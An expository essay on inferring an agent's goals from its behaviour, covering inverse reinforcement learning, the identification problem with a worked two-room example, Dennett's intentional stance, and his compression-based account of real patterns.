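# Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour: the intentional stance, compression and the limits of identification

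## Goals, behaviour and the inference between them

Goal inference means using a record of what a person, animal or machine does to work out what it is trying to achieve. Economists study it as revealed preference, using records of purchases or job choices. Machine learning researchers call their version inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The best-known treatment in philosophy is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

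The problem arises in ordinary work. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) mentions a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a marketing analyst with a log of coupon redemptions, a health researcher who wants to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit, and an engineer who records expert pilots flying a helicopter. Each has a record of situations and choices, but not of how much a choice was worth to the person who made it. Kang calls the problem "inverse" because this information is missing.

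Even an observer with a complete log of an agent's behaviour needs to know its goal to predict what it will do when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods from economics and machine learning, give the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has hardly varied, so past behaviour alone could not show what drivers would do under a lower one. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues used car owners' choices under the existing tax to estimate their preferences, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, bring in more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. If their estimates of the preferences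 were wrong, those predictions could have been wrong too.

### From objective to behaviour

An agent's objective, beliefs and way of planning together produce its behaviour. A woman who takes an umbrella when she leaves the house wants to stay dry, believes that it may rain, and can work out that the umbrella would keep her dry. If any of these were different, she might leave it at home. An observer sees only the behaviour, often only a sample of it, and has to infer what produced it.

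The *planner* is the map from an objective to behaviour, including any biases and errors the agent has. Every observer has to make some assumption about it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption a behavioural model. They point out that a complete account of how human preferences lead to human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. Most IRL algorithms use a much simpler model, in which the agent takes the best available action, with some noise.

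To make this exact, researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward, which is a number that scores each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A score for a whole outcome or history is usually called utility, and "objective" covers both reward and utility.

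A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s and fully describes an agent's behaviour. A deterministic policy assigns probability 1 to a single action in each state.

Since an action can pay off late, the model adds up rewards over time. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 counts for 1 now, for 0.5 if it comes a step later and for 0.25 a step after that. The state value V(s) is the expected discounted total from state s onwards. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected discounted total for an agent in state s that begins with action a. Both depend on how the agent behaves later on, and for an agent that always acts for the best, two equations tie them together:

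Q(s,a) = expected reward of this step + γ × expected V(next state)

V(s) = the largest Q(s,a) among the available actions

An optimal policy uses only actions with the largest Q in their state.

### Two rooms

The running example is a very small MDP with two rooms, A and B, and two actions, stay and move, which always work. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it begins in B and 0 for each step it begins in A, so it still receives 1 for the step in which it leaves B. The discount factor γ is 0.5.

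Take B first. An agent that stays there for ever collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 2. No step pays more than 1, so no policy can do better, and V(B) = 2. In A the agent earns nothing on the current step whatever it does. The best it can manage is to be in B by the next one, which gives V(A) = 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The action values follow:

- Q(A, stay) = 0 + 0.5 × V(A) = 0.5
- Q(A, move) = 0 + 0.5 × V(B) = 1
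- Q(B, stay) = 1 + 0.5 × V(B) = 2
- Q(B, move) = 1 + 0.5 × V(A) = 1.5

Moving is better in A and staying is better in B, so the agent goes to B and stays. There are only four deterministic policies, which makes it easy to check the answer by brute force:

| Action in A | Action in B | Total from A | Total from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| move | stay | 1 | 2 |
| stay | stay | 0 | 2 |
| move | move | 0.67 | 1.33 |
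| stay | move | 0 | 1 |

The agent that always moves gets 1.33 from B, less than Q(B, move) = 1.5, because Q(B, move) is the value of a single detour followed by good choices, while the agent in the table walks back and forth for ever.

Real agents make mistakes, and the most common way to model this is the Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(β × Q(s,a)). The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the agent favours higher-value actions. In both rooms the better action's value is higher by 0.5, so the agent takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5β)). That is 50% at β = 0, where the agent chooses at random, 73% at β = 2 and 99.3% at β = 10. As β goes to infinity, the agent becomes optimal. Much of the model's appeal is that the agent makes mistakes less often when they lose more value.

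The rule uses the optimal Q, so the agent rates each action as though it would act perfectly from then on, even though it won't. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, therefore distinguish it from the maximal causal entropy policy, which also picks actions by an exponential rule but uses values that account for the agent's own future randomness.

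### Entropy, mutual information and description length

Several methods of goal inference use information theory to measure behaviour in bits. The entropy of a random quantity is the average uncertainty about it, −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. In room A, the β = 2 agent moves 73% of the time, so its choice has an entropy of 0.84 bits.

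Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the average number of bits that knowing X gives about Y. It equals the entropy of Y minus the average entropy that remains once X is known. Suppose a coin toss places the agent in room A or B, and a bystander has to guess its next action. Without knowing the room, the bystander has 1 bit of uncertainty about the optimal agent's action, since the agent is equally likely to move or stay. Knowing the room removes that uncertainty, so the mutual information between room and action is 1 bit. It is 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 bits for the β = 2 agent and 0 bits for an agent that always stays.

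Description length is the number of bits needed to state a model and then use it to state the data. Suppose the coin-tosser repeats the placement 100 times and the agent takes the better action 95 times. If the receiver already has the list of rooms, sending the actions one by one takes 100 bits. A shorter message specifies one of the four deterministic policies (2 bits), the number of exceptions (about 7 bits for a number from 0 to 100) and which 5 of the 100 cases they were (about 26 bits), for a total of about 35 bits.

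This message used a policy as its model, but a reward could also serve, and in a large task it may be far shorter. Rawat and Rust quote Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, whose 2000 paper introduced IRL as a formal problem, as saying that a reward function is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior". In chess, for example, the reward fits on one line (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), while a policy needs a move for every position.

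### Estimation and identification

Suppose an observer watches the β = 2 agent in room A, where the true probability of moving is 0.73. The observed share of moves will typically differ from 0.73 by about 0.14 after 10 visits and by about 0.014 after 1,000. This is an estimation error, which shrinks toward zero as the number of visits grows.

An observer could know the agent's exact policy, which is to take the better action 73.1% of the time in each room, and still not know its goal. Even the size of the reward would be uncertain, since an agent with a reward of 2 in B and β = 1 would behave in the same way. This is a problem of identification. An objective is *identifiable* if perfect knowledge of the behaviour would determine it, meaning that no other objective would produce the same data.

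The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced the term "identification" in 1949. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) describes his proposal to reason as if we knew the whole probability distribution behind the observations, which no finite sample provides. Whatever remains uncertain even then is an identification problem, and reducing it requires stronger assumptions or a different kind of data, rather than more data of the same kind.

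The identification problem was recognised before it had that name. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, traces the textbook case to Philip Wright, who noticed in 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which oddly sloped upwards, was really a supply curve. Demand had shifted from year to year, so the observed prices and quantities fell along the supply curve. More data from similar years would have made the estimate of the curve more precise without correcting the analyst's mistake about which curve it was.

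*A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives the standard formal definition for statistical models: a parameter is identifiable if the map from its values to distributions of data is one-to-one. Its simple example of a relation that fails is squaring, because someone who knows that θ² is exactly 4 still cannot tell whether θ is 2 or −2. Assuming that θ is positive gives the answer 2, which is wrong if the assumption is false.

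Goal inference fails the same test. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Rawat and Rust explain part of the difficulty by counting. A policy for the two rooms consists of two numbers, the probabilities of moving from A and from B. These depend on nine other numbers: a discount factor, four rewards (if each action in each room may have its own) and four beliefs about where each action leads. The two probabilities cannot determine all nine without outside information.

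The noise in an agent's behaviour can be explained in more than one way. Some machine learning models give the agent a bonus for the entropy of its choices, so that it values randomness for its own sake. Economists more often suppose that the agent optimises exactly but responds to circumstances the observer cannot see. Kang proves that the two accounts predict identical records of states and actions when their settings are matched, so an observer needs a reason from outside the record to prefer one of them.

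How much this matters depends on what the observer will use the inferred goal for. Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity does no harm when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the application at hand. An engineer who wants a robot to copy an expert in the expert's own surroundings may not care which of those rewards is the true one. Skalse and Abate consider the more demanding aim of learning what a person really prefers, for which a reward that merely reproduces the behaviour is not enough.

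### What the observer may not know

Suppose the agent is in room A and stays there for three steps. Its reward may explain this, since A may be the rewarded room. Its rationality may also explain it, even if the reward is in B. An agent with β = 0 stays three times running in one case out of eight, and an agent that counts only the current step has no reason to move, because a step that begins in A earns no reward whether it stays or moves. Finally, its beliefs may explain it. The agent may want to be in B and plan perfectly well, but think that the door is locked. Both actions in A then have a value of zero, so it has no reason to try the door.

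The observer may not know the agent's reward, its rationality or its beliefs, or may know none of the three. Researchers in IRL usually assume the rationality and the beliefs and solve for the reward. They commonly assume that the agent has rational expectations, meaning that its beliefs match the true probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. For rationality, they commonly assume some form of noisy optimality. Skalse and Abate doubt that any realistic model of human planning will be free of error, so they ask whether a slight error in the model leads to a slight or a large error in the inferred reward.

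## Dennett's intentional stance

An observer who knows neither the agent's goal nor its beliefs can start by asking what a rational agent in its position would believe and want. Dennett introduced this strategy, the intentional stance, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), set out rules for assigning beliefs and desires in *True Believers* (1981), and returned to it in *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007), a chapter for an Oxford handbook. Philosophers call a mental state "intentional" if it is about something, as a belief about the weather is.

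### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with two others. To predict a system's behaviour from the *physical stance*, one finds out what the system is made of and applies the laws of nature. A cook who predicts what will happen to a pot on a hot burner is doing a simple version of this. In principle, someone could predict a chess computer's next move the same way, by tracing the electrical signals through every component from keyboard to printout, but Dennett called this "a pointless and herculean labor".

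From the *design stance*, one ignores what a thing is made of and assumes that it will work as its makers intended. Anyone can tell from an alarm clock's dial when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. For the chess computer, this means working through the program by hand. Predictions from this stance fail if the hardware breaks. To predict what an alarm clock pumped full of liquid helium will do, one has to go back to physics.

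By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for their designers to predict in this way. An opponent could better predict the computer's move by working out the best move and expecting the computer to play it. This is the *intentional stance*, which also assumes that the program is good. A weakness in the program can therefore make the prediction wrong even when every part works as designed. Dennett regarded the choice of stance as purely practical. The same person might take the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve its program and the physical stance to repair it.

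### From rationality to a prediction

In *True Believers*, the predictor first assumes that the system is rational, then works out its beliefs. Dennett's rule is to assign the beliefs the system ought to have: in practice, the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. Someone who has spent an hour in a room will know where the door is, but probably not the ratio of people in glasses to people in trousers. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will itself involve mostly true beliefs. A man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the next barstool is right that he is in a bar, that the stool is close by and that he seems to see a snake.

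The interpreter next assigns desires, again choosing those the system ought to have. For people, Dennett lists survival, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment and the absence of pain, followed by whatever they believe will help them get these things. More specific desires usually need words as evidence. Nobody could tell from a silent customer's behaviour that he wanted a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy. But words can make a desire look more exact than it is, because people often have to ask for something specific to get anything at all.

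The last step is to work out what a rational agent with these beliefs and desires would do. Suppose White has just attacked Black's queen with a bishop. White assumes that Black is rational. Black can see the board and knows the rules, so she believes that the bishop can take her queen. She wants to win, so she wants to keep the queen. White therefore expects her to move it, block the attack, take the bishop or make a bigger threat of her own.

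This rarely picks out a single move. Dennett estimates that in a typical position "perhaps half a dozen" of the many legal moves have any merit. If there are 35 legal moves, narrowing them to six rules out 83%. Treating the remaining moves as equally likely, White's uncertainty falls from 5.1 bits to 2.6. A Boltzmann-rational model would also give each move a probability, but it would need a value for every move.

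Less detailed predictions are safer. An observer may be unable to predict a politician's exact words but still be confident that he will side with the unions against his party. Dennett imagines the US secretary of state announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Nothing like this has ever happened, yet anyone can predict that the president will meet the cabinet, that the secretary will lose his duties during an investigation, and that newspapers will print editorials about it. Nobody could make the same predictions using any usable extension of physics.

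When a prediction fails, people usually start by revising the beliefs they attributed to the agent (he must not have heard), as Dennett observed, or the weight they gave to each goal. They question the agent's rationality last. With the agent that stays in room A, the observer would first suspect a mistaken belief about the door, then a preference for A, and only then bad planning. This order comes from what the observer already presumes about agents in general.

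Dennett defends the presumption by appealing to natural selection. He imagines explorers on a distant planet whose inhabitants look nothing like any creature on Earth. If the inhabitants evolved, their responses to common events will mostly suit their needs, so the explorers can work out what threatens and sustains them and use this to assign beliefs and desires. He accepts that the assignments are circular, since a belief is whatever would make the action sensible given the desires, and a desire is whatever would make it sensible given the beliefs. The need to survive, the regularities in the behaviour and the assumption of good design still constrain the assignments. A machine has no evolutionary history of its own, so the predictor has to rely on its makers' purpose instead, and has much less to go on where that purpose is uncertain.

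### The lectern, the thermostat and the Martian

People use the strategy on almost anything. Dennett applies it to clams, to apple trees that are "cautious" about deciding that spring has come, and to lightning, which an electrician told him always wants to find the best way to ground. He then asks whether it excludes anything. For example, one could suppose that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern with that belief and desire would stay where it is, as this one does.

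He answers that the lectern's beliefs and desires add no predictive power. Everyone already knew that it would stay put, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. An observer can do the same with any record of behaviour, by crediting the agent with a desire to do exactly what it did. A goal therefore has to help the observer predict something they could not easily have predicted without it. Later researchers used Bayes' rule to make an exact comparison of predictions with and without the goal.

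A thermostat is a harder case. We can say that it turns off the boiler when it believes the room has reached the right temperature. Dennett attributes about half a dozen beliefs to it, but they have very little content. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to a different sensor and switch, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat.

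Suppose engineers then give the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December. They also let it choose its fuel and buy from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without being rebuilt, until only one interpretation of its states is practical, though others remain possible. Dennett finds no point in this process at which real belief begins. Richer behaviour in a richer environment rules out more mistaken accounts of the system's goals.

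The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a "unity condition" that would rule out explaining a thermostat's behaviour by goals. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and a physiologist would be unlikely to find anything that all these behaviours share and other behaviour lacks. What unites them is that they are all ways of getting food. A thermostat fails the condition because one simple mechanism already accounts for everything it does.

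Robert Nozick raised a deeper objection. If the lectern doesn't count as having beliefs because people can predict it by easier means, then people may not count either to a clever enough observer. He imagined Martians to whom human beings are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. They track every particle on Wall Street and compute the closing Dow Jones average days ahead without thinking of brokers or bids. Whether human beings have beliefs then seems to depend on who is observing them.

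In 1971 Dennett came close to saying this himself, when he wrote that a thing is an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies of someone" who wants to explain and predict it. By 1981 he wanted to discourage that reading. He now argued that anyone is free to take the stance or not, but that whether it would succeed is an objective matter.

On this view, the Martians miss a real pattern. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. Countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians do not see this, they have missed something about the market, however accurate their predictions.

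Dennett makes the point again with a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. They overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, asking her husband to pick up some wine on his way home with his boss, and both predict that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Earthling needs only her side of the call to predict this, which would look like magic to the Martian, who has to compute every turn and near-collision on the route.

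This answers part of the objection, because the strategy's success rate does not depend on who is looking, and neither does the fact that other finger movements would have placed the same order. But a Martian could discover that fact too, by computing what would have happened if the broker had dialled with another finger, and would only lack the need to use it. The test that excluded the lectern, whether the stance adds to what "we" could already predict, also still depends on who "we" are. Dennett later addressed this in "Real Patterns", where a pattern is real if a shorter description of the data exists, whether or not anyone can find it.

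### Useful fictions, irrational people and Block's machine

Someone could accept that the stance works and still regard the goals as useful fictions. Dennett gave this view some encouragement in 1971, when he wrote that it makes no difference to the calculation whether one speaks of a computer's beliefs or its "Intentional whatnots". Ten years later he claimed that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in rich detail is a believer in the fullest sense.

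Dennett reconciled the two by separating a pattern in behaviour from a pattern in the brain. He considered the pattern in behaviour established beyond serious doubt. Many cognitive scientists also expect to find a matching pattern inside the head, with a separate state for each belief, built from parts much as a sentence is built from words. Dennett thought some version of this "language of thought" hypothesis would turn out to be true, but he denied that it had to be. An observer could therefore be right that someone wants ice cream even if no single part of the brain stores that desire. This is enough to predict what the person will do at an ice-cream van, but not enough for a surgeon or engineer who wants to find the goal inside the system and alter it.

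Irrationality is a more practical problem, since people contradict themselves, deceive themselves and repeat their mistakes. Dennett starts by assuming that people are perfectly rational, then weakens that assumption as the evidence requires. He argues that when someone's beliefs are badly muddled, there is no fact about exactly what they believe for the strategy to miss.

That is reasonable to say about a muddle, but much less so about a regular error. Suppose a man means to save for retirement, but puts it off every year and regrets it every year. An observer who assumes perfect rationality and looks only at his bank statements will conclude that he cares little about his old age, and each further year of statements will seem to confirm it. The observer would do better to learn the pattern of the error, but that requires knowing something about how the man's mind works. Dennett says something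 similar about extreme cases, where people give up on the intentional stance and use a kind of design stance, as an asylum attendant might with a patient who obsessively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests. Putting the error into the planner combines the two stances, but gives the observer one more thing to find out.

The philosopher Ned Block attacked the link between behaviour and mind by imagining a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length, say an hour. Each time the other person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Its replies are as good as an intelligent person's, and the intentional stance predicts them equally well. But the machine only looks up entries in a table, so Block concluded that it has no intelligence of its own.

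One reply is that nobody could build such a table. If a person has 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, a conversation of 20 turns needs 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, entries, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Dennett makes the related point that brains are finite and fast, yet somehow avoid this explosion of possibilities. In practice, then, rich and flexible behaviour is good evidence that a system isn't using a table. But Block's argument was about whether such a machine is conceivable, and the table's size does not settle that. Dennett's more general reply to cases of this kind is that anything that behaved like a person in every way would have a mind, which Block's supporters deny.

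A device that follows a two-entry table, "in A, move" and "in B, stay", has the same policy in the two rooms as an agent that wants the reward in B, so we cannot distinguish them from any record of that policy. If an experimenter moved the reward to A in full view of both, the agent would go to A and stay there, while the device would still go to B. Predicting a system's behaviour well in familiar conditions is therefore weak evidence that we can predict it in unfamiliar ones, unless we know something about how the system produces the behaviour.

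### A scientist who knows only physics

Dennett's account also seems circular as a definition, because he explains the stance in terms of beliefs and desires, and then explains having beliefs as being predictable from the stance. A thought experiment from 2020 offers a way to avoid this circularity. In it, a scientist who understands physics but has no concept of a belief or a goal ends up needing concepts very like them.

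She is studying a blob about 1 cm across. In each trial, a ball rolls down a rugged slope and falls from one of two chutes, 10 cm apart, within 5 seconds. The blob always starts from the same place on the floor below. In more than 90% of trials, the blob is under the ball's chute within 5 seconds, and it never moves faster than, say, 2 cm per second. Her instruments do not record its path.

Now she wants to predict where the blob will be after 3 seconds. To reach the chute in the remaining 2 seconds, it must be within 4 cm of the chute by then. The midline between the chutes is 5 cm from the chute, so the blob must already be on the ball's side. She has used a later event to predict an earlier one, much as people do when they reason from a goal. She could instead have listed the release settings that send the blob left or right, but the slope is so irregular that the list would have no visible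 pattern and would be far longer than "it ends up where the ball does". So far, though, a force like magnetism might simply be pulling the blob towards the ball.

To test this, she puts the slope in a lead-lined box hung in a vacuum. The box closes after the ball has started to roll, and she then switches on a magnetic field inside it that diverts the ball to the other chute. As far as she knows, nothing that happens in the closed box can affect the blob, so it should go where it would have gone without the field, which is now the wrong chute. If it does, a pull from the ball cannot explain this. Her best rule is that the blob does what would have brought it to the ball if she had left the field off. Meeting the ball plays the role of a goal, and the world without the field plays the role of a false belief.

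She has relied only on past regularities and on limits to what can influence the blob, without asking what it *ought* to believe. This is a reason to think that goals and beliefs are more than a human habit of thought, since an observer without that habit would arrive at something similar. It also weakens the argument from the story of Mrs Gardner's telephone call. A Martian who could only compute forwards from particles would be just as amazed if someone glanced at a smooth hillside and predicted that a rolling rock would cross a line painted halfway down. Rocks have no beliefs, so the Martian's amazement does not show that it has overlooked beliefs.

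The argument gives conditions under which this kind of reasoning is useful. It leaves open whether other conditions would also suffice and whether the blob has any goal inside it. Its notion of a goal is also very simple, because meeting the ball is a single event that either happens or does not, while a reward function also has to specify how much of one good thing an agent would give up for another.

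## Compression as the test of a real pattern

The lectern failed Dennett's test because attributing beliefs to it added nothing to what people could already predict, so the result depends on who is predicting. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) proposes a test that does not refer to an observer. A pattern in some data is real if the data have a description shorter than a verbatim copy.

Dennett was answering critics of his earlier comparison between beliefs and centres of gravity. Peter Smith had objected that centres of gravity are useful fictions, while Fred Dretske had objected that they are perfectly real. Dennett replied that anyone can define abstract points at will. His "lost sock center" is the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as the moon's centre of gravity, but no scientist has a use for it, whereas centres of gravity help physicists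 describe real forces. He wanted an account of this difference that would also cover beliefs and desires.

### Nine hundred dots

Dennett used one program to print six frames of 900 dots each, in ten rows of ninety. The program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to make a row of black bars that he calls "bar code", and it added noise in amounts that varied between frames. Two frames have 25% noise. *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs* (Brons, 2019) puts the cleanest at 1% and the noisiest at 50%. At 50%, each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, and nobody can see the bars.

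Sending a frame dot by dot, as a verbatim copy or "bit map", takes 900 bits. A sender could instead describe the bar code and list the dots that depart from it. At 1% noise there are about nine such dots, and giving the position of each takes 10 bits, so the list takes about 90 bits. At 10% noise, the list has 90 entries and takes 900 bits, as many as the bit map.

A better code exploits the fact that exceptions are rare. If a share p of the dots is wrong, the best possible code spends an average of H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on each dot, which is the entropy of a choice between "wrong" and "right". The total for the exceptions is 900 × H(p):

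| Noise | Wrong dots | Bits to list positions | Bits with the best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

The sender also has to state the bar code itself, which might take another 30 bits. At 25% noise the whole message is about 760 bits long, so the bar code is a real pattern in that frame, even though a plain list of exceptions would not show the saving. At 50% the message is slightly longer than the bit map. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse later ran a similar test on six 65 KB checkerboard images with increasing noise. The compressed files were 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB, according to Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?*.

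Dennett took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description much shorter than the series can reproduce it. Giving each frame a name and sending only the name would not help, because a general system would need names for all 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, and those names would be as long as the bit map. Attributing to an agent a desire to do exactly what it did fails in the same way, since it fits any record of behaviour but doesn't shorten the description.

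A pattern can allow a shorter description even if nobody can see it. Translating a noisy frame into hexadecimal digits, four dots to a digit, hides the bars because they are ten dots wide, but anyone who translates the digits back can still use the shorter description. Similarly, chess experts can remember a position from a real game after a glance but do much worse with randomly placed pieces, while novices find both equally hard.

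The drawback of this test is that an observer may be unable to tell that a pattern is absent. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, points out that the length of the shortest description, known as Kolmogorov complexity, is not computable. Finding a shorter description shows that there is a pattern, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that there is none. The noise in Dennett's noisiest frame, for example, came from a pseudo-random number generator, which he admits in a footnote is itself a short program. The program that printed the frame is therefore a short description of it, although nobody could find that program by looking at the dots.

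The same calculation works for behaviour. Suppose the coin-tosser places a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 in room A or room B 100 times. The agent takes the better action about 62% of the time. A message that states the policy, the number of exceptions and where they fall takes about 101 bits, while a plain list of the actions takes 100. With 1,000 placements, the same kind of message takes about 963 bits instead of 1,000. The agent and its goal are the same in both cases, but when a goal has a weak influence on behaviour, this kind of message saves bits only if the record is long.

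### A chess player made of dots

Dennett moves from dots to beliefs using the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. The game runs on a grid of cells, each either on or off. At every tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns on if exactly three are, and otherwise turns off. Anyone who knows the present state of the grid can compute the next one with certainty, so the physical stance never fails here.

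People who watch the grid soon start talking about groups of cells instead of single cells. A "glider" is a group of five cells that changes shape and reappears one square further along a diagonal after four ticks. An "eater" can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Using these objects, they can predict roughly what a large arrangement will do without computing each cell, although stray debris may spoil the prediction. They can also build things from these objects, including a universal Turing machine, which can run any computer program. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were 1 mm wide, the machine would be about 3 km across.

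Such a machine could run a chess program, though someone who did not know this would see only a vast flicker of dots. An observer who guessed it and worked out which streams of gliders stood for which moves could predict the next stream by looking for a good chess move. The prediction could fail if the program played badly or debris broke the machine, but the alternative is to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, about 10¹⁸ steps.

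The chess description saves the work of computing individual cells, which is a different kind of saving from the one in the frames. The opening state of the grid and Conway's rule already give an exact description of everything that will happen on it. The chess description does not shorten that description, and nobody could recover the individual cells from it. Attributing a goal can therefore help a predictor even when it gives no shorter exact description of the data. Dennett uses the word "compression" for both kinds of saving.

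Dennett argues that the saving is just as large when we predict what people will do, such as that a man will duck from a thrown brick. We can also use beliefs and desires to work out what would change the outcome. A restaurant in New York that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window will draw a bigger crowd than one in Tokyo with the same sign, because more passers-by will understand it. Changing the colour of the letters will affect the size of the crowd much less than changing what they mean.

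### Simple rules and accurate rules

The same data often have several short descriptions. Gładziejewski's example is the 16-digit string 0110111001101110. He scores a rule by adding the length of the block it repeats to the number of digits it gets wrong. Repeating "01" eight times costs 2 + 10 = 12 bits, and repeating "01101111" twice costs 8 + 2 = 10, so he prefers the longer rule. Two rules that he does not consider do better still. Repeating "10" eight times costs 2 + 6 = 8 bits, and repeating "01101110" twice costs 8 + 0 = 8. A very simple rule with six errors ties with a longer one that makes none. (The scoring flatters the simple rule, since a receiver would also need to know where its errors fall.)

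More data would break this tie. If the string goes on in the same way, the simple rule will make three errors in every eight new digits and the longer one will still make none. But an observer may have good reason to keep the simple rule, as Dennett shows with two gamblers who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses the plain bar code and allows for a high rate of error. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated rule and is wrong only 5% of the time. When Brown objects that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance, Jones replies that he is getting rich by betting on it.

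Suppose Jones is wrong 25% of the time and both men bet a dollar at even odds. Jones makes an average of 50 cents a bet and Brown makes 90. But if Jones's rule is easy enough that he can place two bets for each of Brown's, Jones makes more money. Which rule is better depends on what errors cost and how much time the gambler has. Dennett sees the same choice throughout science. Engineers use Newton's mechanics where Einstein's would be more accurate, and economists assume perfectly rational traders with perfect information. The Boltzmann-rational model also trades accuracy for simplicity, since it uses a single number, β, to account for every departure from the best action, whatever the cause.

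### Rival accounts of one person

Dennett next supposes that Brown and Jones each have an account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. The two accounts agree in outline, differ in detail and predict her behaviour about equally well. Where their predictions differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones. The difference may be serious, as when Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can put his mistake down to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. If neither man can find a pattern in his own mistakes that would help him improve his predictions, in Dennett's view there may be no further fact about which account describes her real beliefs.

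Some accounts can still be refuted. Someone might insist that Ella did not believe the gun was loaded, because some fantasy that had just occurred to her made her mistake the bullets for chocolates in foil. Each excuse like this makes the account longer, until it is no better than a list of what she did.

The argument extends W. V. Quine's thesis that two manuals for translating a language could fit everything its speakers say and do and still disagree, with no fact about which is correct. Quine compared people who share a language to bushes clipped into the same elephant shape, with different twigs and branches inside. Donald Davidson, who applied the idea to interpreting people's beliefs, thought this indeterminacy fairly harmless. He compared two such interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature.

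Dennett thinks this comparison fails, because a forecast in Fahrenheit never contradicts the same forecast in Celsius, whereas Brown and Jones would bet against each other. Both kinds of case arise in goal inference. A reward of 1 in room B with β = 2 and a reward of 2 with β = 1 are like two temperature scales, because they always predict the same choices with the same probabilities. The accounts of Ella predict different choices, so a longer record could in principle separate them. The tie would last only if they stayed equally successful overall however much data came in, which seems likely to be rare. Dennett accepts that one account may often do better in the end, and claims only that this need not always happen.

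### How real is a belief?

Dennett places five philosophers on a scale of realism about beliefs. Jerry Fodor is the strongest realist, since he holds that beliefs are real only if the pattern in people's behaviour matches structures in their brains. On his view, the brain contains a clean pattern that errors obscure, just as noise obscured the clean bars the program printed.

Dennett made a second set of frames to show another way a pattern can arise. He scattered black dots around five evenly spaced columns, most densely at the centre of each. A program then picked vertical groups of three dots at random and changed each group to its majority colour. After many rounds the blurred columns had fairly sharp edges, although no step had drawn a bar. Dennett and Paul Churchland suggest that language similarly makes beliefs look more definite than they are, because people have to describe their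 states of mind in separate words. Brons distinguishes two kinds of noise. Interference on a telephone line corrupts a signal that was once clean, but the hiss on a recording was there from the start. He argues that Dennett's comparison with beliefs only makes sense if the noise is like the hiss. If so, an agent that acts against its apparent goal 5% of the time may have no purer goal inside it for an engineer to find.

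Davidson comes next on the scale. He thinks beliefs are real and that statements about them are a kind of indirect measurement. Dennett agrees, but calls his view "mild realism" because he thinks that two conflicting patterns can be equally real. Richard Rorty is less of a realist than either, and holds that the pattern exists only in the eyes of those who see it. Dennett objects that astrologers also see elaborate patterns, but people have only got rich by selling those patterns to others, never by betting on them.

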